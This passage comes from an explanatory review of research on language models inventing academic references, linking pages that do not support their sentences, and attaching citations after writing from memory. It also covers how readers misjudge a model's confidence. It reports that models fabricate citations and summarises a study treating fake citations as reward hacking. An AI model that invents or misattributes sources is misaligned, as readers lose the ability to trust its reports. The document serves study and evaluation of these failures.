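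A familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model can recall the fact in question. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer. The model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. The paper exists, so a reader who only looked up the title would not have noticed the error.

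*Do I Know This Entity?* separately found internal signals of whether a model can recall facts about an athlete or a film. Such signals may also explain why the models Fan and colleagues tested guessed more about obscure real papers than about invented ones. A novice who asks for "the paper by" a scientist they read about in the news supplies the kind of name that can trigger a guess. But the Karpathy case is one example from one small model, so it can't show how many fabricated references arise this way.

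Training may add to the problem. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that a fabricated citation looks as credible as a real one to any judge who doesn't check it, and that checking is impractical in most training. If so, preference training rewards models for adding citations whether or not they exist. The paper tests this by comparing versions of the same model before and after each training stage. If models fabricated citations only because they didn't know the literature, fabrication should depend on how hard a reference is to remember, not on how the model was rewarded.

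### How often models invent references

The usual historical baseline is a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. Walters and Wilder asked the models for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated (reported in Naser, 2026, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*).

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 on 40 fields of computer science. They counted a reference as invalid if they couldn't find any work with a closely matching title. DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest rate of invalid references, at 14%, followed by GLM-4.5 at 21% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 22%. The rate was 51% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for Tencent's small Hunyuan-A13B.

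Turning on web search and step-by-step reasoning together did not consistently help. The average rate rose from 52.7% to 54.8%, and ten of the 13 models changed by less than four points. GPT-5 worsened from 43% to 59%, while Baidu's ERNIE improved from 76% to 68%. However, Xu and colleagues reached the models through a third-party service whose settings may not have activated the developers' own search tools, so the result is weak evidence about search in ChatGPT or Gemini.

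Rao and Callison-Burch did use the developers' own search tools, with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and their results are more encouraging. About half of the entries contained an error, but most of the errors were small. The models omitted 10.1% of all details and invented 1.8%. Of the 1,372 entries with errors, 65% had one or two, and only 14 had three or more details from a different work. The prompt named a real paper, though, so the task was easier than finding a paper that supports a claim.

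Much of the remaining error in the same study was avoidable. When the researchers looked up each paper in bibliographic databases and had the models correct their entries against the results, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Software can also copy a reference directly from a database, without relying on a model to generate it.

Naser's own audit covered ten models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer versions were not always better. GPT-5-mini did much better than GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude Haiku 3.5 (48.8%).

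### Why the rates differ so much

These studies measured quite different things under similar names:

| Task | Models | Web search | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short literature reviews (2023) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | no | the work does not exist | 55% and 18% |
| Exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in computer science | 13 | in some runs | no work has a closely matching title | 14–95% |
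| At least eight references, or a choice from a supplied list | 10 | no | title, authors and year do not match a real work closely enough | 11–57% |
| Entry for a named paper | 3 | yes | any of up to nine details is wrong or missing | 49% |

Xu and colleagues' prompt made invented references more likely. It required an exact number of references and allowed no explanations or apologies, so a model that could recall too few real papers could not give a shorter list without breaking the instructions. People rarely write prompts like that, and the researchers call their rates a controlled baseline, not an estimate of how often models invent references in ordinary use.

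By contrast, Naser's prompt told models to cite only papers they were confident exist. The models still failed often, but the matching rule accounts for many of the failures. The rule gave up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and a reference needed 80 to count as real. A reference with exactly the right title but the wrong authors and year would score 60 and count as hallucinated, while Xu and colleagues would accept it.

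When Naser lowered the threshold to 65, the range shrank to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the share of all references that failed fell from 42% to 17%. An automated web search for 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79 confirmed 71 as real. Many of the references counted as hallucinated were evidently real papers with some details wrong.

The audit's overall rates also understate how often models invent references from memory. When models had to recall references themselves, 74.1% of the references failed if the prompt asked for recent advances, and 55.0% failed if it asked for the most important papers. Both figures are higher than the overall 42%, so the total must include other prompts, probably ones that supplied a list of real papers to choose from.

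In Naser's control condition, the prompt told the models not to cite papers, and none of the 3,030 answers contained references. Naser also concludes from this that models fabricate references only when asked for them, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction.

Audits of published papers have to make the same choices. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts only works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong. This definition gives a much lower rate than counting every wrong page number, but it is closer to what a novice needs to know, which is whether the paper exists.

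### Familiar topics and famous papers

Models invent more references on topics that fewer people have written about. Naser cites a 2025 study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In Naser's own data, the failure rate was 27% for AI and 50% for structural engineering, where less of the research is published openly online.

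Models are particularly weak at citing recent work, as the gap between 74.1% and 55.0% suggests. Xu and colleagues found that 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, a year that was barely in the models' training data, if at all. A novice who asks for "recent studies" after seeing a headline is therefore requesting the references that models are worst at recalling.

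Search reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the models got 92.7% of details right for popular papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. The models searched for nearly all of the recent papers, so they seem to have trouble finding the right record or copying it correctly. Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of details right for recent papers, much better than the other models.

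Most of the real references that models recall are to famous papers. Naser found that the median verified reference had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, whereas the typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. Researchers also prefer to cite well-known papers, but *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models have a stronger preference for them. When Xu and colleagues repeated their prompts, the real papers that came up most often were also well known, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a method for analysing medical images.

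Some models may keep their fabrication rates low partly by citing fewer, more famous papers. GPT-5-mini, the most accurate model in Naser's audit, gave about half as many references as most of the others, and its real references had a median of 1,036 citations. This is a sensible way to avoid inventing references, and it can suit a novice, because famous papers are easier to find and other researchers have examined them more closely. About 92% of GPT-5-mini's real references were also free to read, compared with roughly half of the literature. But a famous paper may be old, and a later, less famous one may have corrected it.

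### The newest models

Models from 2026 still invent many references when they can't search. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. About 35% of responses from the five newest models, all from 2026, were invented references, and only about 32% had every checked detail right. The rest were mostly real papers with wrong details, or no reference at all.

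Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it gave a reference only about half the time. If 10.2% of all its responses were fabricated, about 20% of the references it gave were. Declining is the right response when a model doesn't remember a paper, but only two of the 26 models did it often. Models could also name a real paper but describe it incorrectly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but got the authors right less than half as often.

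Newer models may also cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a project on research-level mathematics, compared 2025 and 2026 models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families without internet access. The 2026 models gave far more references, so the number of fabricated references per response grew in every comparison, even where the fabricated share did not. The researchers suggest that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, so a model without the tool may still cite but make up the references. They haven't tested this explanation. If it is right, a chatbot that cites well with search could cite badly without it.

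A newer chatbot did much better in one test. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave 44 references on a topic in cosmology, all of them correct, whereas the models the researchers had tested in mid-2025 made many errors. ChatGPT can normally search the web, which probably explains much of the difference from the biomedical results. Only four of the 44 references were among those a human expert had chosen for the same topic, so a list of real papers can still differ greatly from what a specialist would recommend. The other 40 aren't necessarily bad choices, since experts would also disagree with one another.

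### Invented references in published papers

Researchers also take references from chatbots, and some don't check them. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 23 of the 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Invented references have therefore reached the literature that readers use to check other references.

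Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for nonexistent references among the 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. The researchers first searched two large databases for each title and found matches for 95.1% of the references. From the rest, they removed items that were not academic works, corrected titles that their software had misread, and looked up what remained on Google Scholar.

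A reference that still had no match might be real but have a misspelled title or cite an obscure book, and papers contained such references long before chatbots existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the share of unmatched references before language models came into wide use as the ordinary error rate, and counted only the excess above it as invented. For example, if 1.5% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.9% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of the 2025 references were invented. This method estimates how many references are invented but does not identify which ones.

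By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were invented, as were 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most of the growth was in papers with only a few unmatched references. When bioRxiv preprints with invented references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of those references were still there.

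The excess could have other causes. For example, databases may not yet have indexed very recent papers, which would make references to them harder to match, whereas papers cited in 2020 had had years to be indexed by the time of the audit. But the excess was larger in fields and papers whose wording suggested more use of language models, which supports the researchers' explanation. Their estimate also leaves out some inventions, such as a real title with invented authors. Even at the highest of these rates, about 98% of references in published papers are not inventions of this kind.

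The audit matters more to someone who checks a reference by looking for it in other papers. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, without having found the works themselves. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing share of unmatched references already had such entries. Their own method accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, so it would have accepted an invented reference that enough papers had cited.

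Several citations of the same title may go back to one mistake. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cited a real paper, about a method called AugMix, under the same wrong title. Google Scholar showed 220 citations under that title. The error probably came from a website's "cite" button, and other authors repeated it.

A search that finds nothing is still a useful warning that a reference may be invented. In the biomedical study, models rarely repeated fabrications already in the literature, so most titles they invent should appear nowhere else. A search can miss a real work that is new or not in English, but a supposedly important paper that no search engine can find probably doesn't exist.

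Asking the chatbot whether a reference is real is a poor check. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and the models classified only 38% correctly on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. They mostly rejected real references, which suggests that something about the test biased them towards rejection, and a chatbot with a working search tool may do better. Asking for references again in a new conversation may be more informative, since invented references tend to vary more between attempts than remembered ones. In Naser's audit, 88.9% of the references that a model gave at least twice in three attempts were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave once. The supplied lists may have inflated the 88.9% figure, because papers chosen from a list are real and easy to repeat.

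The most reliable check is to find the work on the publisher's page or in a library database and compare its title and authors with those in the reference. A DOI makes this quick, because entering it at doi.org should open the right paper. If it opens a different paper, the DOI may be the only error, so a title search is still useful. Search-augmented chatbots sometimes invent web addresses too, and these fail when clicked.

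## Whether linked sources say what the answer says

A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence beside it. Suppose a chatbot with web search explains why wintergreen candy sparks and writes "The wintergreen flavouring absorbs ultraviolet light and gives it off again as blue light", followed by a link. The claim is true, but the linked page may not exist, or may never mention ultraviolet light. The page may even make the same claim, although the model wrote the sentence from memory and then picked a page that seemed to fit.

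Researchers test separately whether a cited source exists, whether it backs the statement beside it (citation support), and whether the model's statement depended on it (citation faithfulness). Readers can check that a source exists by clicking the link, but they have to read the page to judge support. They can't check faithfulness themselves, because that takes an experiment on the model.

### From the search query to the link

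The search query is the first thing that can go wrong. "Why does candy spark" may bring up recipes, while "triboluminescence wintergreen" brings up physics. A novice's question rarely contains the technical term, so the model has to supply it.

Models often search badly. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify the errors in agents' step-by-step records. On 100 tasks from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, GPT-5-mini used ineffective queries in 41 tasks and stopped too early in 20. In another 20, it relied on the short extracts in the search results without opening the pages. Models are also sometimes unable to open a page because many websites block automated visitors. This happened in 392 of the 4,666 steps that MiroThinker-30B, an open model, took on the same tasks.

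The linked page may also be a poor source. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* examined 3,081 links that Microsoft's Copilot gave in answers about dietary supplements. It classed 72.7% of them as unverified, mostly blogs and other unregulated medical websites. This label is only a rough guide to reliability, since a blog can be right and the verified group included the websites of food and drug manufacturers.

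Next, the model condenses what it has read. A page might report that one compound, methyl salicylate, converted ultraviolet light to blue light in crushed sugar, but the model might note only that "flavourings make candy glow". The model then has to put a link after its sentence. It will probably pick the right page out of three, but with sixty it could easily pick a wrong one, such as a page about lightning.

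Many of these faults never appear in the final answer. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, 72% of MiroThinker's steps contained a technical error, such as using the wrong tool, but it still answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, 25% of its steps contained such an error, but it answered just 17% of the questions correctly. A search with few technical errors is therefore a poor sign of a good answer, and most studies check the finished text instead.

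### Whether the page exists

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether links open. They used software to request each of the roughly 23,000 web addresses in reports that ten models and agents, all since replaced, had written on 100 research questions. They looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page must once have existed, so they counted the address as stale. Otherwise, they counted it as hallucinated.

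By this measure, the share of addresses that never existed ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 5% and 18% of links failed when stale pages were included. Four of OpenAI's search-augmented models had no stale links, so all their failed links were apparently invented. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that these models wrote some addresses without retrieving them.

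The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, so the combined rate mostly reflects that agent. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search-augmented models. Long research evidently doesn't have to produce more invented links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may have been able to cite only pages it had visited, but they can't inspect either system.

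Google's agent averaged 113 links per report, about 15 of which led to pages that apparently never existed. OpenAI's agent averaged 41 links, of which one or two led to such pages.

#### Is the rate a minimum?

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive doesn't have a copy of every page that ever existed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 links fail, of which 50 are invented and 50 led to real pages that have since gone. If the archive has copies of only 40 of those real pages, the method counts the other 10 as invented, giving a rate of 6% instead of 5%.

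The researchers acknowledge this problem in a footnote but argue that other parts of the method lower the estimate by more. For example, they didn't count an address as failed if the server refused access, as publishers' websites often do with automated visitors. When they reopened a sample of these addresses in a full browser, 84% led to a paywall or another block. An invented address on the same website might lead to the same block, so the method could miss some invented addresses.

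However, the method also counted an address as failed if the connection broke down, and about half of such addresses in the sample belonged to working websites. Because there are errors in both directions, the range of 3% to 13% is better read as an estimate than as a minimum.

#### Differences between fields

Rao and colleagues also had three somewhat newer models answer questions from 32 fields. The share of links that failed ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine, compared with only 5.3% in medicine for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

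These figures include stale pages as well as invented addresses, so they shouldn't be read as rates of invention. Stale pages may be common in medicine because health organizations often revise and move their guidance. The researchers also took the addresses from the records of the models' search tools, not from the text of the answers, so many of the failures may be dead pages in a search index. The figures still suggest that the choice of chatbot can matter more than the field.

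#### An automatic check

Software can catch most dead links before the reader sees them. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program, urlhealth, that requests an address and looks for an archived copy if the page is missing. They let three models use it to find and replace dead links while answering 435 questions. The share of links that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

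The result for GPT-5.1 may be slightly too favorable, because another breakdown of the same experiment still lists 1.8% of its addresses as probably invented. For 10% to 20% of each model's addresses, the program couldn't determine whether the page existed, though most of those in the browser sample belonged to working websites. The program also helps only if the models act on its warnings. In an earlier trial, the small GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

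A link checker tests whether a link works, not what the page says. A model that replaces a dead link about candy with a working link about lightning would score better on this test without helping the reader. The experiment didn't measure whether the replacement pages supported the sentences that cited them.

Dead links are probably becoming less common. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that older AI search tools invented links to news stories and cited copied versions of articles. In tests of models from late 2025 and early 2026, nearly all links opened.

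### Whether the page supports the sentence

Those tests come from *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), in which 14 models wrote research reports with links. The researchers ran three checks on each sentence and the page it linked to. Software tested whether the link opened. A language model then judged whether the first 5,000 characters of the page were on the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page backed the sentence's specific facts, numbers and dates. A sentence failed this last check if the page contradicted it or didn't contain the facts, or if the judgment was uncertain. The researchers call this a "fact check", but it tests whether the sentence agrees with the page, not whether it is true.

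The table shows seven of the 11 commercial models:

| Share of checks passed | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

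With GPT-5.4, the link after the sentence about wintergreen would almost certainly open, and the page would probably be about light from crushed crystals. There would be only about an even chance that the page explained what the flavouring does. A novice who saw "triboluminescence" in the title might well take that as confirmation of the sentence.

Newer models did not consistently do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59%, up from 52% for Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models that cite more sources are more likely to mix up what each one says. GPT-5 Mini had the most citations to check and the lowest support of the commercial models.

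The failure rates here, 23% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 41% for GPT-5.2, are broadly similar to those in Fan and colleagues' test, 30% for Opus 4.5 and 53% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The low scores are more believable because two different methods gave the same order and roughly the same rates.

#### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make before writing:

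| Share of sentences the page supports | 2 calls | 10 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls | 150 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 46% | 38% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 74% | 61% | 59% | 58% |

The links worked and the pages were on topic at every depth. The researchers conclude that models mix up which claims came from which pages as the number of pages grows. That seems plausible, and a novice who chooses a deep research agent because it looks more thorough should know about it.

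But part of the drop may come from how the study matched sentences to links. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software also assigned it to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link. If longer research leads to longer passages with a single link at the end, more sentences get checked against a page that the model may have cited only for the last one. Readers can't tell which sentences such a link covers either, but in that case the model has placed its links badly and has not necessarily misread the pages.

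The samples also seem small. The share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per model instead of the 130 the study describes. Reports written after two tool calls can't contain many links, so the high starting scores of 79% and 80% are especially uncertain.

#### Where the error comes in

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced unsupported sentences in three open-source systems back to the agent that introduced the error. In these systems, searchers extract or summarize text from web pages, researchers combine that material into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. They compared each agent's output with its own input, so they did not blame an agent for accurately passing on another's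 mistake.

The sentence about wintergreen could go wrong in four ways under this scheme. If the flavouring appeared nowhere in the orchestrator's input, the sentence is a hallucination. If it appeared in a note without a source, the orchestrator has relied on uncited material. If the note included a source but the report doesn't, the sentence lacks a citation. And if the claim rests on two pages, one about the light nitrogen gives off and one about what the flavouring absorbs, a link to only one is insufficient.

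Agents that handled one page at a time made few mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts from single pages lost important context. Summaries that combined several pages had mistakes in 62% of the sampled sentences, and researchers' notes had mistakes in 71%. The orchestrator's rate was much lower, at 31%, but 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports started with it.

These figures are consistent with each other partly because not every bad note ends up in the report. The tracing method also works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent with an error. If the researcher and the orchestrator both made errors in the same sentence, the method counts only the orchestrator's, so the orchestrator's share may be somewhat too high.

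About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations. In most of the others, the claim had a basis in the system's notes, but the citation was missing or incomplete. Such a claim may well be true and have a real source, even though a novice reader can't find that source.

Of the sentences that needed a citation, 58.7% had one that supported them in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own notes instead of web pages, which its developers could presumably fix. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, often invented statistics and cited pages that didn't contain them. Its reports still scored about as well for overall quality as MS-Agent's, so a report can read well even when almost none of its citations support its claims.

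Hirsch and colleagues also tried two simple fixes on AI-Q. In one, they gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes. In the other, they instructed it not to use information without a citation. Each fix raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70% without lowering the quality of the reports. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so chance could account for some of that gain.

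The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, so individual rates are rough. The study traced errors on only 20 questions, and the systems it tested aren't the ones inside ChatGPT or Gemini. But the pattern makes sense, since each time an agent rewrites material from several pages, it has another chance to lose the link between a claim and its source.

#### Newer results and results from medicine

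More recent tests of open deep research systems also found weak support for their claims. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 100 reports from each of two systems. It found claims with no basis in the retrieved pages in 25 reports by Open Deep Research and 80 by Step Deep Research. Open Deep Research runs on GPT-5, so GPT-5 was judging its own work, which may have helped that system. On the citation measure of DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of research tasks, Open Deep Research scored 0.47 and Step Deep Research scored 0.41.

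According to Rao and colleagues, that benchmark's developers had reported much higher citation accuracy for commercial systems in 2025, from 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent to 94% for Claude with search. The systems are different, so this doesn't show that support has got worse. Studies also use different methods. Checking only sentences with links misses unsupported sentences that have no link, whereas Hirsch and colleagues count a missing citation as a failure. Rao and colleagues also note that the benchmark assumes the cited pages exist, which can make support look better than it is.

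In medicine, SourceCheckup, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, tested whether the links models gave existed and whether the sources supported the answers. Rao and colleagues report that it found only 40% to 70% of links were valid when models had no web access, and that models with search avoided inventing links. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports that even with search, working links did not guarantee that the sources fully supported the answers. Onweller and colleagues found the same gap.

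Some of the disagreement between studies probably comes from how they grade partial support. A page might say that wintergreen candy glows blue without explaining why. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* has a separate grade for sources that support only the broader topic or some of the claims. A test with only two grades has to pass or fail such sources, and Onweller and colleagues' rule would mostly fail them.

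A sentence can be supported by its source and still be false, like the claim about friction that links to a hobbyist's page. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) therefore checks whether each statement has support and whether the supporting page is credible. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that a source has to suit the reader's purpose. A sound trial in adults may support a sentence about a drug without showing a parent whether the drug is safe for a child.

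### Whether the model used the page

Even if the page exists, is reliable, and says that the flavouring turns ultraviolet light into blue light, the model may have written the sentence from what it learned in training, without using the page. Writing a statement first and then attaching a source that seems to fit is called post-rationalization.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the source, the source supports the statement, and the source had a causal effect on the statement. A citation can therefore be unfaithful even when its source supports the statement.

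One can't see a causal effect in the finished text, because a faithful citation and a post-rationalized one can look identical. Wallat and colleagues propose changing the documents and watching what the model does:

1. Alter the relevant fact in the cited document. If the page now says that the flavouring gives off green light, a model that relied on it should write "green", or else use another source or its memory. If it still writes "blue" and still cites the altered page, the citation was not faithful.
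2. Add irrelevant material. If the words "wintergreen flavouring" appear at the end of an article about lightning, the model should still cite the page about candy. If the citation moves to the lightning article, the model is probably matching words.

The second test used Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. The model answered questions using five passages from Wikipedia. The researchers then copied a few words from an answer into a different passage and asked again. When they added the words to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of the cases where the original statement reappeared. When they added them to a relevant passage that the model had not cited before, it cited it in 57% of such cases.

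The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. That figure is how often the model cited the bait in the condition where it did so most, not the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalized.

#### A repeat with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

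They also added a control, measuring how often the model cites the same passages when no words have been planted in them. This matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. The researchers chose these passages because the model had cited them, so the rate without planted words was 100%. With planted words, the model cited them somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the control, the researchers would have mistaken the effect of their selection rule for post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues' result of 55% for passages of this kind is hard to interpret because they had no such control.

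For relevant passages that the model had not cited before, the control rate is zero, so the results are easier to read. The table shows how often the citation moved to the passage with the planted words. The last column gives the range for three search agents that other researchers had developed from the same model by rewarding it for correct final answers:

| Source of the passages (question set) | Original model | Three agents trained on correct answers |
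|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (NQ) | 14.0% | 12.8–14.7% |
| Wikipedia (QAMPARI) | 9.1% | 7.5–13.4% |
| Wikipedia (HAGRID) | 14.8% | 13.6–18.6% |
| Other web pages (RAGTruth) | 2.9% | 3.6–5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as about one unfaithful citation in seven. That fits two of the three sets, but the rate in the third is closer to one in eleven. The much lower rate on other web pages may be more relevant to chatbots that search the open web. However, those answers were also longer, and the researchers can't tell which difference explains the lower rate.

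The rate also doesn't exactly measure the share of unfaithful citations. The test would miss post-rationalization if a model answered from memory but still cited the right passage despite the bait. It could also overcount, because the altered passage does contain the planted words, and a model told to answer only from the passages might cite it to follow that instruction. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility and haven't ruled it out. The test most clearly shows that a few matching words can be enough to make a model cite a passage.

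None of the agents trained with rewards for correct answers did significantly better than the original model, and one, R-Search, did significantly worse on the web pages. This is unsurprising, since the reward depended mainly on the final answer and never on whether the citation was right.

But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more. On two of the Wikipedia sets, training would have had to halve the rate for the experiment to detect the effect clearly, and on the web pages the rate was only 2.9%, so it could not have fallen that far. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, though their developers had trained them to search for themselves. Training on correct answers might still improve citations when agents choose their own pages.

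### Does it matter if the page is right?

A reader may reasonably not care whether the model read a linked page before or after writing the sentence it supports. If a reliable page explains that the flavouring turns ultraviolet light into blue light, the reader has good evidence for the sentence either way. People also write down things they have known for years and then look up a reference. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for supporting pages afterwards. Wallat and colleagues class these citations as unfaithful, even though all of them could be correct.

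The order matters more when sources disagree. Suppose the model has learned the false explanation that friction makes the sugar glow, and its search returns nine pages about electric discharge and one hobbyist's page about friction. A model that based its answer on the pages would probably explain the discharge, but one that looked for a page matching its memory would cite the hobbyist. A check that the cited page exists and supports the answer would find no problem, and the novice would not learn of the other nine pages.

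Faithfulness also affects what a reader can conclude from checking a few links. If a model builds its sentences from the pages it reads, three good links are some reason to trust the fourth. But if it attaches pages because they share words with its sentences, the fourth page may share the words without supporting the claim. Khan and Bhuyan worry that a reader will open such a page, find the wording there and feel reassured. In their example, the support is also weak, since a cartoon's plot summary is an odd source for a film's cast, and a careful reader would notice that. A novice reading about an unfamiliar science would be much less likely to notice a similar mismatch.

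Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave out the citation. Readers would then at least know to look for a source elsewhere, though many would probably prefer a correct link to none. A page that supports the sentence is enough for a settled fact, such as why wintergreen candy glows blue, but when a claim is disputed, the reader also needs to know what was on the other pages, which a single link can't show.

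## What readers without expertise believe and learn

Most novices decide how much to believe a claim, such as that nitrogen makes candy spark, without looking at a source. The model's token probabilities could help them, because these are a rough guide to whether an answer is right. But chatbots don't normally display these probabilities, so readers have only the wording to judge by.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured two gaps between language models and their readers. The calibration gap is the difference between how confident readers are in a model's answer and how confident the model is. If a model gives its answer a probability of 46% but explains it so smoothly that readers put the chance at 95%, the gap is 49 percentage points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model and its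 readers can tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader who says "60%" about every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time is well calibrated overall but can't tell which answers are wrong.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 US adults online, showed each of them 40 questions with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in subjects such as high-school physics, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Newer models have replaced all three, but the results are mostly about how readers judge answers.

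In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the models' default explanations. The table shows how often a randomly picked right answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and questions | Using the model's own confidence | Using readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
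| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing. Those who thought they knew a subject well were not significantly better at judging answers about it.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the confidence ratings into bands and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. Suppose readers are about 90% confident in each of 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and about 50% confident in each of another 100, of which 45 are right. The bands are off by 30 and 5 points, so the average error is 17.5 points. For GPT-3.5's answers, the readers' average error was about 29 points, mostly from overconfidence.

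The choice of questions probably accounts for some of that overconfidence. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because the model and its readers were rating the same answers.

The second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Readers were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling which answers were right. With the long explanations, they rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% for the nine-word versions.

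#### When the wording matches the model's confidence

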